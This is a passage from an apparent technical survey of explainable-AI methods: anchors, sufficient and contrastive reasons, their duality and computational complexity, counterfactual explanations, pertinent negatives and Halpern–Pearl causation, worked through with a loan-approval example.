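These methods need a description of the model that a solver can process. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed a method that only needs to run the model. An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the input and keeps the decision the same with high probability. If a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be "if a review contains both 'not' and 'bad', then its rating is positive".

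An anchor's precision is the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution gets the same decision as the original input, given that the rule applies to it. Its coverage is the probability that the rule applies to an input drawn from that distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% and, among the rules that reach it, prefer the one with the highest coverage. They generate inputs by taking replacement values from real rows for tabular data and by replacing words with similar ones for text.

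The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates the precision of each candidate rule by sampling, and spends most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to rank. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step so that one bad early choice doesn't ruin the result. It accepts a rule only when the samples show with high confidence that its precision is above the threshold.

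Choosing the sufficient reason with the highest coverage can give a different answer from choosing the one with the fewest features. Suppose again that income and debt are independent and 5% of applicants have a guarantor. Both of A's sufficient reasons have a precision of 100%, but "guarantor" covers 5% of applicants and "high income and low debt" covers 25%, so the longer reason has higher coverage. If half of all applicants had a guarantor, the shorter reason would have higher coverage.

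For B, a precision threshold of 90% allows the rule "high debt" alone, which has 95% precision and slightly more coverage than "high debt and no guarantor". But this rule omits B's lack of a guarantor, even though B would have got the loan with one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which approximates the model near the input by a weighted sum of features. The 26 participants had all studied machine learning and could answer "I don't know". On data about people's incomes, those who had seen one anchor made a prediction 43% of the time and were always right when they did. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction 89% of the time and were right in 68% of those cases. But both groups were about 98% accurate after one explanation on data about former prisoners, and LIME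 was slightly more accurate after two explanations on the income data.

Anchors work less well for borderline decisions. One person in the income data had a 57% predicted chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex, age and occupation, so it applies to hardly anyone else.

### Checking anchors with a solver

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested whether anchors were sufficient over the whole input space. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and used a solver to look for an input that satisfied the anchor but got a different decision. When the solver found one, they repaired the anchor by starting from the full input and dropping features one at a time, leaving the anchor's own features until last.

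| Data set | Anchors that were not sufficient | Average features in an anchor | Average features in a sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Some counterexamples are ordinary cases. In a data set of animals, the anchor for classifying a pit viper as a reptile was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same data set also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

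Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, estimated how often anchors fail for small neural networks. They counted the inputs that satisfied an anchor and the share that got the same decision as the original input. The anchors' reported precision was about 99%, but the estimated precision differed from the reported figures by an average of 13 percentage points for lending, 25 for recidivism and 34 for income. When they counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original, the differences fell to 8, 21 and 20 points.

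In defence of anchors, they only have to hold with high probability under a chosen distribution, whereas the solver rejects an anchor if it finds a single counterexample, however unlikely. The counts also weight every combination of values equally, including combinations that hardly ever occur. A change of distribution alone can produce gaps of this size. For example, the precision of "high debt" falls from 95% to 50% if half of all applicants have a guarantor.

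Ribeiro and colleagues also measured precision on real cases they had set aside. For boosted trees, it was 96% on the income data, 95% on recidivism and 99% on lending. The 95% came from the same recidivism data on which nearly every anchor for a similar kind of model failed the solver's test.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the solver checks don't show that anchors fail to meet their stated precision. But a bank that gives B the rule "if high debt, then reject" should add that the rule holds for 95% of its current applicants with high debt, because B could otherwise easily take it for a guarantee.

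### Reasons that hold with high probability

Full guarantees often require long explanations, so other researchers have also relaxed the definition. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a local δ-sufficient reason as a set S for which

Pr(f(z) = f(x) given that z_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where z comes from a chosen distribution. This is the precision condition for anchors, with δ as the threshold.

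The relaxed definition is awkward because keeping more features can lower the probability. When 5% of applicants have a guarantor, the model rejects 71% of all applicants but only 47.5% of those with a high income, so adding B's high income to an empty explanation lowers the probability of rejection.

This means that dropping one feature at a time can fail to find a minimal set. For B and a threshold of 70%, the algorithm first keeps the debt, because high income and the lack of a guarantor give a probability of only 50% without it. It then drops those two features, because high debt alone gives 95%. After one pass it returns {high debt}, which is not minimal because the debt could now be dropped too, leaving the empty set with 71%. Even repeated passes can fail to find a minimal set, because it may be necessary to drop two features at once.

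A threshold can also be too low. At 70% in this example, an explanation of B's rejection that cites no features would pass, because the model rejects most people. A useful threshold must be higher than the share of all inputs that get the same decision.

### Why the smallest reasons are hard to find

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, or about a billion for 30 features. For a neural network, checking just one set is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. Finding the smallest set is harder still. It involves deciding whether there exists a set of at most k features that keeps the decision the same for every setting of the others. Problems that combine "there exists" and "for every" in this way belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that this problem is as hard as any in that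 class for neural networks, and NP-hard for decision trees.

Bassan and colleagues compared these local reasons with global ones. A global δ-sufficient reason is a single set of features for the whole model. It qualifies if the probability in the definition above, averaged over all inputs x, is at least δ. Global reasons turn out to be much easier to find:

| Kind of reason | Smallest by inclusion | Smallest by count |
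|---|---|---|
| Local, exact | polynomial time for decision trees; one NP-hard check per feature for neural networks | NP-hard for decision trees, Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks |
| Local, probabilistic | NP-hard even for decision trees | for neural networks, no approximation within any bounded factor unless P = NP |
| Global, probabilistic | polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, over a fixed data set | approximation within a constant factor, over a fixed data set with independent features |

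The difference comes from averaging. Learning B's income made B's decision harder to predict, but learning an applicant's income makes the decision easier to predict on average. Two random applicants get the same decision 59% of the time, or 70% of the time if they have the same income. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global figure, so dropping features one at a time works again.

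This doesn't help B much, because a global reason identifies the features that matter to the model in general, and B wants to know about one rejection. With δ = 1, a global reason must include every feature that ever makes a difference, which in the loan model means all three. The polynomial-time result also concerns probabilities over a fixed data set, so its guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside that set.

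### Provable answers for additive networks

Local sufficient reasons are easier to find if the features don't interact, as in a linear model, where each feature adds its own amount to a score. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest sufficient reason for such models in log-linear time, about as long as it takes to sort a list.

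Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, extended this approach to a kind of neural network. A neural additive model computes

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small network that takes only one feature. The model answers "yes" if the total is at least zero. Each small network can have a complicated shape, but the features still don't interact.

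For each feature, the algorithm calculates how far the score could fall if only that feature changed. Suppose the total score is 2.0 and the largest possible falls are 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Because the contributions add up, freeing the last three features can lower the score by at most 1.8, which is less than 2.0. Fixing the first feature is therefore enough. If we had freed features in order from the largest fall to the smallest, we would have had to keep the second and third fixed.

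These figures come from a neural network verifier, a program that proves facts about a network's outputs over a range of inputs. The algorithm narrows the bounds on each fall only until it can rank the features, and it can process all the features in parallel. It then uses binary search to find how many of the most important features it has to hold fixed.

Bassan and colleagues compared this with the usual method of dropping one feature at a time, both in a fixed order and in an order based on how sensitive the model is to each feature:

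| Data set | New algorithm | Fixed order | Order by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new explanations provably cite the fewest features that suffice, but they took longer to compute on the home-equity data. Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took only five to seven seconds and gave shorter explanations, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. The samples missed narrow dips in the small networks' outputs. This comparison is more informative than the solver checks on anchors because both methods here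 were meant to establish the same guarantee over the same range.

Real models often need interactions between features. In the loan model, low debt matters only if the applicant has a high income and no guarantor. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) let each small network take several features. They proved that finding the smallest explanation is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if a constant limits the number of features per network.

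They found two ways around this. One is to build the model so that its features fall into small groups and interact only within their own group. The algorithm can then treat a group much as it treated a single feature. On each of nine data sets, it found smaller explanations on average than both versions of the usual method, and it was faster than both on seven. On the home-equity data, the average explanation contained 21% of the features and took about 12 minutes, compared with at least 55% and 50 minutes for the usual method.

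The other way is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency. Suppose two small networks both use a feature that the explanation leaves free. When the feature is 0, the first contributes −2 and the second 3. When it is 1, the first contributes 3 and the second −2. The total is 1 in either case, so the answer stays "yes". The stronger test adds each network's lowest contribution, even though the two occur at different values of the feature. This gives −4, so the test rejects the explanation. Every explanation that passes is sufficient, but it may include more features than necessary. The method gave the smallest explanations on only four of the nine data sets, although it was the fastest on eight.

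### Guarantees within a small ball

Most of these guarantees for neural networks cover only inputs within a small radius of the original. In the main experiments by Refaeli and colleagues, the radius was 0.1. This restriction makes verification easier and keeps explanations short, but "sufficient" then means sufficient only for inputs within that radius.

In the earlier case, B owes $30,000 and the limit for low debt is $20,000. If a radius of 0.1 corresponds to $5,000, every debt in the ball is between $25,000 and $35,000, which the model treats as high. If the bank codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, a change of 0.1 can't turn one into the other, so B's income and lack of a guarantor can't change either. The model therefore rejects every input in the ball, and the smallest provably sufficient explanation of B's rejection is the empty set.

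A radius large enough to include debts under $20,000 would add the debt to the explanation. The explanation would still omit the lack of a guarantor, because nobody in the ball would have one.

Empty explanations also occur in practice. In the experiments with grouped features, the average explanation for the breast-cancer data contained 1.6% of the 30 features, or about half a feature. At least half of the explanations must therefore have been empty, which means that no change within the ball could alter the prediction for those patients.

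This guarantee is useful to a doctor who worries that a small measurement error might have changed the result. The doctor can't use it to learn which measurements distinguish this patient from someone with a different diagnosis. A bank also couldn't use such a guarantee to tell B that it rejects everyone with high debt and no guarantor, because that claim covers people who differ from B by far more than 0.1.

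## Testing whether the cited features are necessary

A guarantor is sufficient for A's approval, but A would still get the loan without one. A claim of necessity therefore needs its own test, and the right test depends on the claim. Writers on XAI use "necessary" for at least three different claims:

- Changing this feature alone would flip the decision.
- This set of features is a minimal one whose change can flip the decision.
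- This feature belongs to every sufficient reason.

In the loan model with two outcomes, these features meet each description:

| Claim | Applicant A (approved) | Applicant B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it alone flips the decision | none | debt; guarantor |
| Minimal set whose change can flip the decision | {income, guarantor}; {debt, guarantor} | {debt}; {guarantor} |
| Belongs to every sufficient reason | none | debt; guarantor |

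The top and bottom rows always agree, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. If a sufficient reason omits income, its features guarantee the decision, so changing income alone can't flip it. Conversely, if changing income alone can't flip the decision, the other features together guarantee it, and dropping the redundant ones leaves a sufficient reason that omits income. One can therefore test whether a feature belongs to every sufficient reason without listing those reasons, by holding the other features fixed and checking whether changing that one can change the decision.

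It can be much harder to test whether a feature belongs to at least one sufficient reason, which Huang and colleagues call being "relevant". They prove that this problem is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the output. All three of A's features are relevant, but none is necessary. An explanation that listed only individually necessary features would therefore be empty in A's case, so A needs the claim about sets of features.

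### Contrastive reasons

A set of features C can flip the decision f(x) if

f(z_C, x_rest) ≠ f(x) for some input z,

where the features in C take their values from z and the others keep their values from x. C is a contrastive reason if it can flip the decision and no smaller subset of C can. A sufficient reason has to hold for every z, whereas a contrastive reason needs only one z that works.

A would lose the loan if A's income fell and the guarantor withdrew. Neither the income nor the guarantor was necessary by itself, but A needed at least one of them. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, calls a contrastive reason a "necessary reason" and writes it with "or" for this purpose. The formula for approval shows both kinds of reason:

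(I ∧ D) ∨ G = (I ∨ G) ∧ (D ∨ G)

The left side lists A's sufficient reasons and the right side A's contrastive reasons. If the bank told A, "Your income and your guarantor were necessary," A would probably conclude that losing either would have meant a rejection, which is false. The bank should say that A needed one or the other.

### How each kind of reason determines the other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, showed that the complete list of sufficient reasons for a decision determines the complete list of contrastive reasons, and vice versa. Each contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason, and the same holds with the two kinds of reason swapped.

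They derived this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, but a direct proof is short:

1. A set that can flip the decision meets every sufficient reason. If it missed one, the features in that reason would keep their values and guarantee the original decision.
2. A set that meets every sufficient reason can flip the decision. If it couldn't, the features outside it would be sufficient, and dropping the redundant ones would leave a sufficient reason that the set doesn't meet.
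3. The sets that can flip the decision are therefore exactly the sets that meet every sufficient reason, so the minimal ones are the same too.

Similarly, a set of features is sufficient exactly when it includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason. If it includes none from some contrastive reason, changing the features in that reason can flip the decision while the set stays fixed, so the set isn't sufficient. Conversely, if a set isn't sufficient, some change to the features outside it flips the decision, so those features include a contrastive reason that shares no feature with the set.

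A's sufficient reasons are {G} and {I, D}. A set that overlaps both must contain G and at least one of I and D, so A's contrastive reasons are {I, G} and {D, G}. The same method recovers the sufficient reasons from the contrastive ones, because a set that overlaps both {I, G} and {D, G} must contain either G or both I and D. B has a single sufficient reason, {D, G}, so its contrastive reasons are {D} and {G}.

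Using the duality requires a complete list of reasons. If the bank tells B only that lower debt would have brought an approval, B can't work out what guaranteed the rejection. If the bank adds that a guarantor would also have worked and that there are no other contrastive reasons, B can infer that high debt and the lack of a guarantor were together sufficient for the rejection.

Complete lists can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every reason of both kinds for boosted trees trained on six data sets, which took between 0.1 and 17 seconds per decision on average:

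| Data set | Sufficient reasons per decision | Contrastive reasons per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 8.1 | 10.6 |

Contrastive reasons tended to be shorter than sufficient ones, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features. But someone given one contrastive reason for a decision on the German credit data sees only one of about 67.

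Even a partial list can expose a fault in a model. In another experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network. For one real "6", many of the single-pixel contrastive reasons were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The neural network often left a few grey pixels there, which real images rarely have, and the classifier had learned to use them to identify fakes.

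A fairly simple procedure finds one contrastive reason. It starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each at its actual value if a different decision would remain possible. For A, fixing the income first still allows a rejection. Fixing the debt as well would rule out a rejection, so the debt stays free, and so does the guarantor, by the same test. The resulting contrastive reason is {debt, guarantor}.

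Finding the smallest contrastive reason is also easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason. It only requires checking whether changing the values of at most k features can flip the decision, while a sufficient reason must preserve the decision for every possible setting of the remaining features. Bassan and colleagues note that the contrastive problem takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-hard for neural networks.

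### Which change, and to which decision

A contrastive reason identifies the features to change but not their new values. This makes no difference for yes-or-no features, which can change in only one way. But if the model uses the amount of debt, B can't learn from "change the debt" how much to repay.

Darwiche gives the example of Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. A classifier diagnoses her with a certain disease. Her weight and blood type form a contrastive reason. There are six ways to change both, since her weight has two other possible values and her blood type has three, but only three of the six flip the diagnosis. A more general kind of necessary reason solves this by giving a range of values, such as "overweight, or any blood type except O". Every change that makes this statement false flips the diagnosis.

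Darwiche and Ji defend the word "necessary" even for the simpler kind of reason. If every feature in such a reason changes, either the decision changes or it stays the same for a different reason. For example, a patient with diabetes, normal weight and blood type B gets the same diagnosis as Lara. The two patients share only diabetes, which doesn't guarantee the diagnosis, so the reason must be different.

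When a model has more than two outcomes, the duality covers only changes that lead to some other decision, whichever it is, but B may want a particular one. Darwiche deals with this by merging all the outcomes except the desired one. Suppose the bank again offers two kinds of loan, and B wants the premium one. "Standard" and "reject" become "not premium". High debt is sufficient for "not premium", and so is the lack of a guarantor. The only minimal set that includes a feature from each of these reasons is {debt, guarantor}, so B would have to change both. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) instead compute causes for both the actual and the alternative outcome and compare them.

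### Counterfactual explanations as a search problem

A counterfactual explanation includes the feature values that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for explaining automated decisions to the people affected without describing how the model works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was denied a loan but would have got one with an income of £45,000.

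They treat finding such an explanation as a search for an input x′ that is close to x and gets a desired output y′:

minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs far from y′, and d(x, x′) penalizes inputs far from the original. In practice, the search keeps the model fixed and repeatedly finds the best x′ and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

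The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes the features comparable, so a change of $1,000 in debt doesn't count as a thousand times larger than a change of one year in age.

Using absolute rather than squared differences encourages sparsity, meaning that few features change. Suppose an applicant's score has to rise by 2, and each unit of the first feature adds 1 while each unit of the second adds 0.8. The sum of absolute differences is smallest when the first feature rises by 2 and the second stays the same. Squaring penalizes large changes disproportionately, so the sum of squared differences is smallest when the first rises by about 1.2 and the second by about 1.

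Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school admission test (LSAT) and their race. The network predicted a below-average result for one Black student, and they searched for changes that would give an average one:

| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
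|---|---|---|---|
| *Original student* | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

With plain squared differences, the search mostly changed the GPA, to an unrealistic 5.3, because GPA has a much smaller numerical range than the LSAT. Only the recommended distance left the GPA unchanged. All three counterfactuals changed the student's race, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race.

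### What one counterfactual proves

Suppose the bank tells B, "With low debt and a guarantor, you would have got the loan." Running the model confirms this, which shows that the two changes together are enough for approval when B's income stays the same.

Changing both features flipped the decision, but this doesn't prove that both had to change, since either change alone would have been enough. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a set of features that can flip the decision a "weak" contrastive explanation if it may contain redundant features. Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the model can reveal this redundancy.

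If a counterfactual is the closest one under a distance like those above, undoing any of its changes restores the original decision, because otherwise the result would be an even closer counterfactual. But a larger change to fewer features might still have worked. In the scoring example, the closest solution by squared differences changes both features, although raising the first by 2 would be enough. This can't happen if the distance is the number of features changed, known as the Hamming distance. Bassan and colleagues point out that counterfactuals and contrastive reasons then coincide.

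A counterfactual also doesn't prove that no other route leads to the same outcome. "With low debt, you would have got the loan" contains no redundant change, but it doesn't mention that a guarantor would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant. With the distance measure they recommend, the counterfactuals for white law students left race unchanged, even though the same network's predictions for Black students depended on race.

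Finding several counterfactuals doesn't show that the list is complete. Ruling out other ways to change the decision requires showing that no other contrastive reason exists, which takes a solver or a check of every combination. An omission could matter a great deal to someone who wants to use counterfactuals to challenge a decision.

With images, a search for the closest counterfactual can produce barely visible changes to a few pixel values that make a network label the image differently. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual has to be realistic as well as close.

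### Features whose absence matters

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, introduce "pertinent negatives", features whose absence is necessary for the model's decision. In their example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. They also define "pertinent positives", a minimal set of present features that is enough for the decision when everything else is absent.

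To find a pertinent negative, they search for a small addition δ to the input x₀ that changes the predicted class. The search minimizes

c · max{score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term falls as another class's score overtakes the original class's, until the lead reaches κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and sparse. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct realistic inputs. It reconstructs unrealistic ones badly, so this term steers the search away from them. For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would turn the digit into a 5.

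*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation. However, the version by Dhurandhar and colleagues allows only additions, so its results depend on what counts as absent. In their digit images, a black pixel counts as absent. If the bank records high income, low debt and a guarantor as 1 when present and 0 when absent, B's missing guarantor and lack of low debt are both pertinent negatives. If the bank records high debt as 1 instead, B's high debt is already present, so the search can find only the missing guarantor. A has all three features under the original coding, so A's approval has no pertinent negatives, although it has two contrastive reasons.

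Pertinent positives have a similar weakness, which again comes from having to choose a baseline. Under the original coding, the model rejects an applicant with no features, so the smallest pertinent positive for B's rejection is the empty set.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. Experts reviewed explanations for 15 invoices from each category. They accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 86.6% and 88.2% of the supporting features that two earlier methods picked out. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not in a high-risk country. The experts agreed that a vendor in such a country would have raised the risk because the amount was already high.

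The experts' approval shows that the explanations seemed reasonable to people who knew the work, not that they describe the network correctly. The additions changed the predicted class every time, but the search keeps only additions that do. The method also chooses its own foil. One medium-risk invoice could have moved to either low or high risk, and the explanation contrasted it with high risk because that took a smaller change. Dhurandhar and colleagues add that pertinent negatives are most useful when the classes are similar. An image of a microwave lacks so many features of an aeroplane that a list of them would overwhelm the reader.

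### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies the two criteria to simulated cars that a neural network steers around obstacles. To reproduce a crash, an engineer needs a set of obstacles that is sufficient for it, but preventing the crash requires knowing which obstacles to remove.

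In one paper's example, a car on a track hits obstacle 6. The sufficiency test starts with an empty track and searches for a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash. The necessity test starts with the full track and searches for a minimal set whose removal prevents that crash. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because the other set is still there. Removing 1 and 3 together does, although those two obstacles wouldn't cause the crash by themselves.

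The set {1, 3} shares at least one obstacle with each of these sufficient sets, as the duality would suggest. But the duality is not guaranteed to hold here, because the sufficiency test runs only one scene, with all the other obstacles removed. An extra obstacle could make the car steer away earlier and avoid the crash. So an engineer who keeps a sufficient set and moves the other obstacles has to rerun the simulation to see whether the crash still happens.

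The necessity test also uses a narrow foil. It counts hitting a different obstacle as a different outcome, so removing the cited obstacles prevents the original crash but might lead to another.

Yaacov and colleagues used two driving simulators with 15 track configurations between them, and collected 100 crashes on each configuration, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They didn't allow removing the obstacle that the car hit, since that would be a trivial answer. Their algorithm removes random groups of obstacles and ranks each obstacle by the size of the smallest group that included it and whose removal prevented the crash. It then removes obstacles in that order until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any that it didn't need to remove.

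This took fewer simulation runs on average than trying every set in order of size, for every configuration and number of obstacles. The reduction varied widely. On one track with 15 obstacles, the average fell from 161 runs to 52, but on another with 19 obstacles it fell only from 340 to 324.

They then tested whether necessary explanations help find counterfactuals, meaning similar scenes without the original crash. With a limit of 400 runs per crash, their method used a third of the runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs which scenes are likely to be safe.

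In the simpler simulator, random search and the new method both found a counterfactual every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In the more realistic simulator, no method always succeeded, but the new method had the highest success rate on every track. Its counterfactuals were also closer to the original scene than those of the other two methods in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search.

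## Redundant causes, and whether the claim is about the model or the world

Under the but-for test, applicant A's approval has no single cause, because A qualifies twice, once through income and debt and once through the guarantor. Several definitions of causation are meant to handle this kind of redundancy, but they give different results for A.

Most of them use structural causal models. Such a model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A "context" is a setting of all the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

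The two-outcome loan model is a very simple case. The context determines an applicant's income (I), debt (D) and guarantor (G), and one equation, Y = (I ∧ D) ∨ G, determines the decision. None of the three features affects another.

### Two versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2005, and Halpern modified it in 2015. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give the modified version. Having the values X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if:

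1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other values x′, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test. In the 2005 version, the variables in W may also take values that they didn't actually have, so one can switch off a backup cause and test the other cause without it. Each of A's features then passes:

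| Feature tested | Switched off | Decision with the feature | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | guarantor | approve | reject |
| Low debt | guarantor | approve | reject |
| Guarantor | high income | approve | reject |

Switching features off can make a feature look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose an applicant has a high income, high debt and a guarantor. If we change the debt to low and remove the guarantor, the decision depends on income, but this applicant's actual debt was too high for the income to help. The 2005 version therefore also requires that, with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs if only some of the variables in W change. Here, removing the guarantor without changing the debt leads to a rejection, so the high income is not a cause. A's features all meet this requirement.

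The modified version doesn't allow switching off A's guarantor while testing A's income. Changing only one of income, debt or guarantor still leads to approval, and so does changing income and debt together. Changing the guarantor along with either income or debt leads to rejection. Changing all three also leads to rejection, but this set is not minimal. The actual causes are therefore the pairs {I, G} and {D, G}.

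These pairs are also A's contrastive reasons. The two notions coincide here because the features don't affect each other, so holding some at their actual values is the same as leaving them alone.

Both versions give the same three features a causal role. A's guarantor is a cause of the approval under the 2005 version but only part of a cause under the modified version.

### When the order of events matters

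When one cause pre-empts another, the modified version can identify a cause that the but-for test misses. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test.

The causal model has separate variables for throwing and hitting, and Billy's rock hits the bottle only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit it. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold this fixed and suppose that Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have stayed intact. Her throw is therefore an actual cause, and Billy's is not.

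The same can happen inside a bank's software. Suppose the program first checks for a guarantor, approves the loan if there is one, and checks income and debt only if there isn't. It makes the same decision as before for all eight kinds of applicant, but for A it never runs the second check. If we remove the guarantor while holding fixed that the second check doesn't run, nothing approves the loan. The guarantor is now an actual cause by itself, and A's income and debt are not part of any actual cause.

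Two programs can thus give the same output for every input and still differ in what caused a particular decision. Changing inputs and recording outputs cannot reveal this difference. Finding out which route led to A's approval requires looking at the program's intermediate steps.

### Halpern's definition of an explanation

Halpern defines an explanation relative to a set K of contexts, which we can think of as the situations that the recipient considers possible. X = x explains an outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

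- **Necessity.** In every context in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, at least one feature in X belongs to an actual cause of the outcome. The rest of that cause may lie outside X.
- **Sufficiency.** Setting X to x produces the outcome in every context in K.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.
- **Possibility.** X = x and the outcome both hold in at least one context in K.

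If K contains all eight kinds of applicant, A's approval has two explanations, {guarantor} and {high income, low debt}. The guarantor meets the necessity condition even for A, because it is part of the actual cause {high income, guarantor}.

These explanations are the same as A's sufficient reasons. Chockler and Halpern prove that the necessity condition follows from sufficiency and minimality if the features don't affect each other, every combination of values is possible, the features include everything that directly affects the outcome, and some combination prevents the outcome. Someone who explains a model in terms of its inputs, and treats every combination of input values as possible, can therefore skip the necessity check.

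Whether a fact is enough to explain a decision can depend on what the recipient already knows. If the recipient knows that A's debt is low, A's high income is enough to explain the approval, because the model approves everyone with a high income and low debt.

Now suppose the recipient knows about the guarantor but not about A's income or debt. The model approves the loan in every context they consider possible, so even "A has a high income" passes the sufficiency condition. But for all they know, A's debt is high, in which case the guarantor alone caused the approval. The necessity condition therefore rules out the high income as an explanation.

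Few explanations of real models meet these conditions in every context, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, which have two scores. The first score, α, is the probability that the necessity condition holds, given that X = x and the outcome both occurred. The second, β, is the probability that setting X to x produces the outcome.

In the earlier population where income and debt are independent and 5% of applicants have a guarantor, high income has a β of 0.525 as a partial explanation of approval, so it is sufficient for approval only about half the time. Its α is about 0.95, because it is part of an actual cause of approval for every approved high-income applicant except those with high debt, who needed their guarantor.

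### Scores for ranking methods

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) adapted α and β to test LIME and SHAP, two methods that rank a model's features by importance. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which measure a feature's average contribution when it is added to different combinations of the other features.

Calculating α exactly is usually too expensive, so they estimate it with a program that searches for counterfactuals. For each of N inputs, they request n different counterfactuals and count how many the program finds:

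Necessity of a feature = (number found when only that feature may change) / (n × N)

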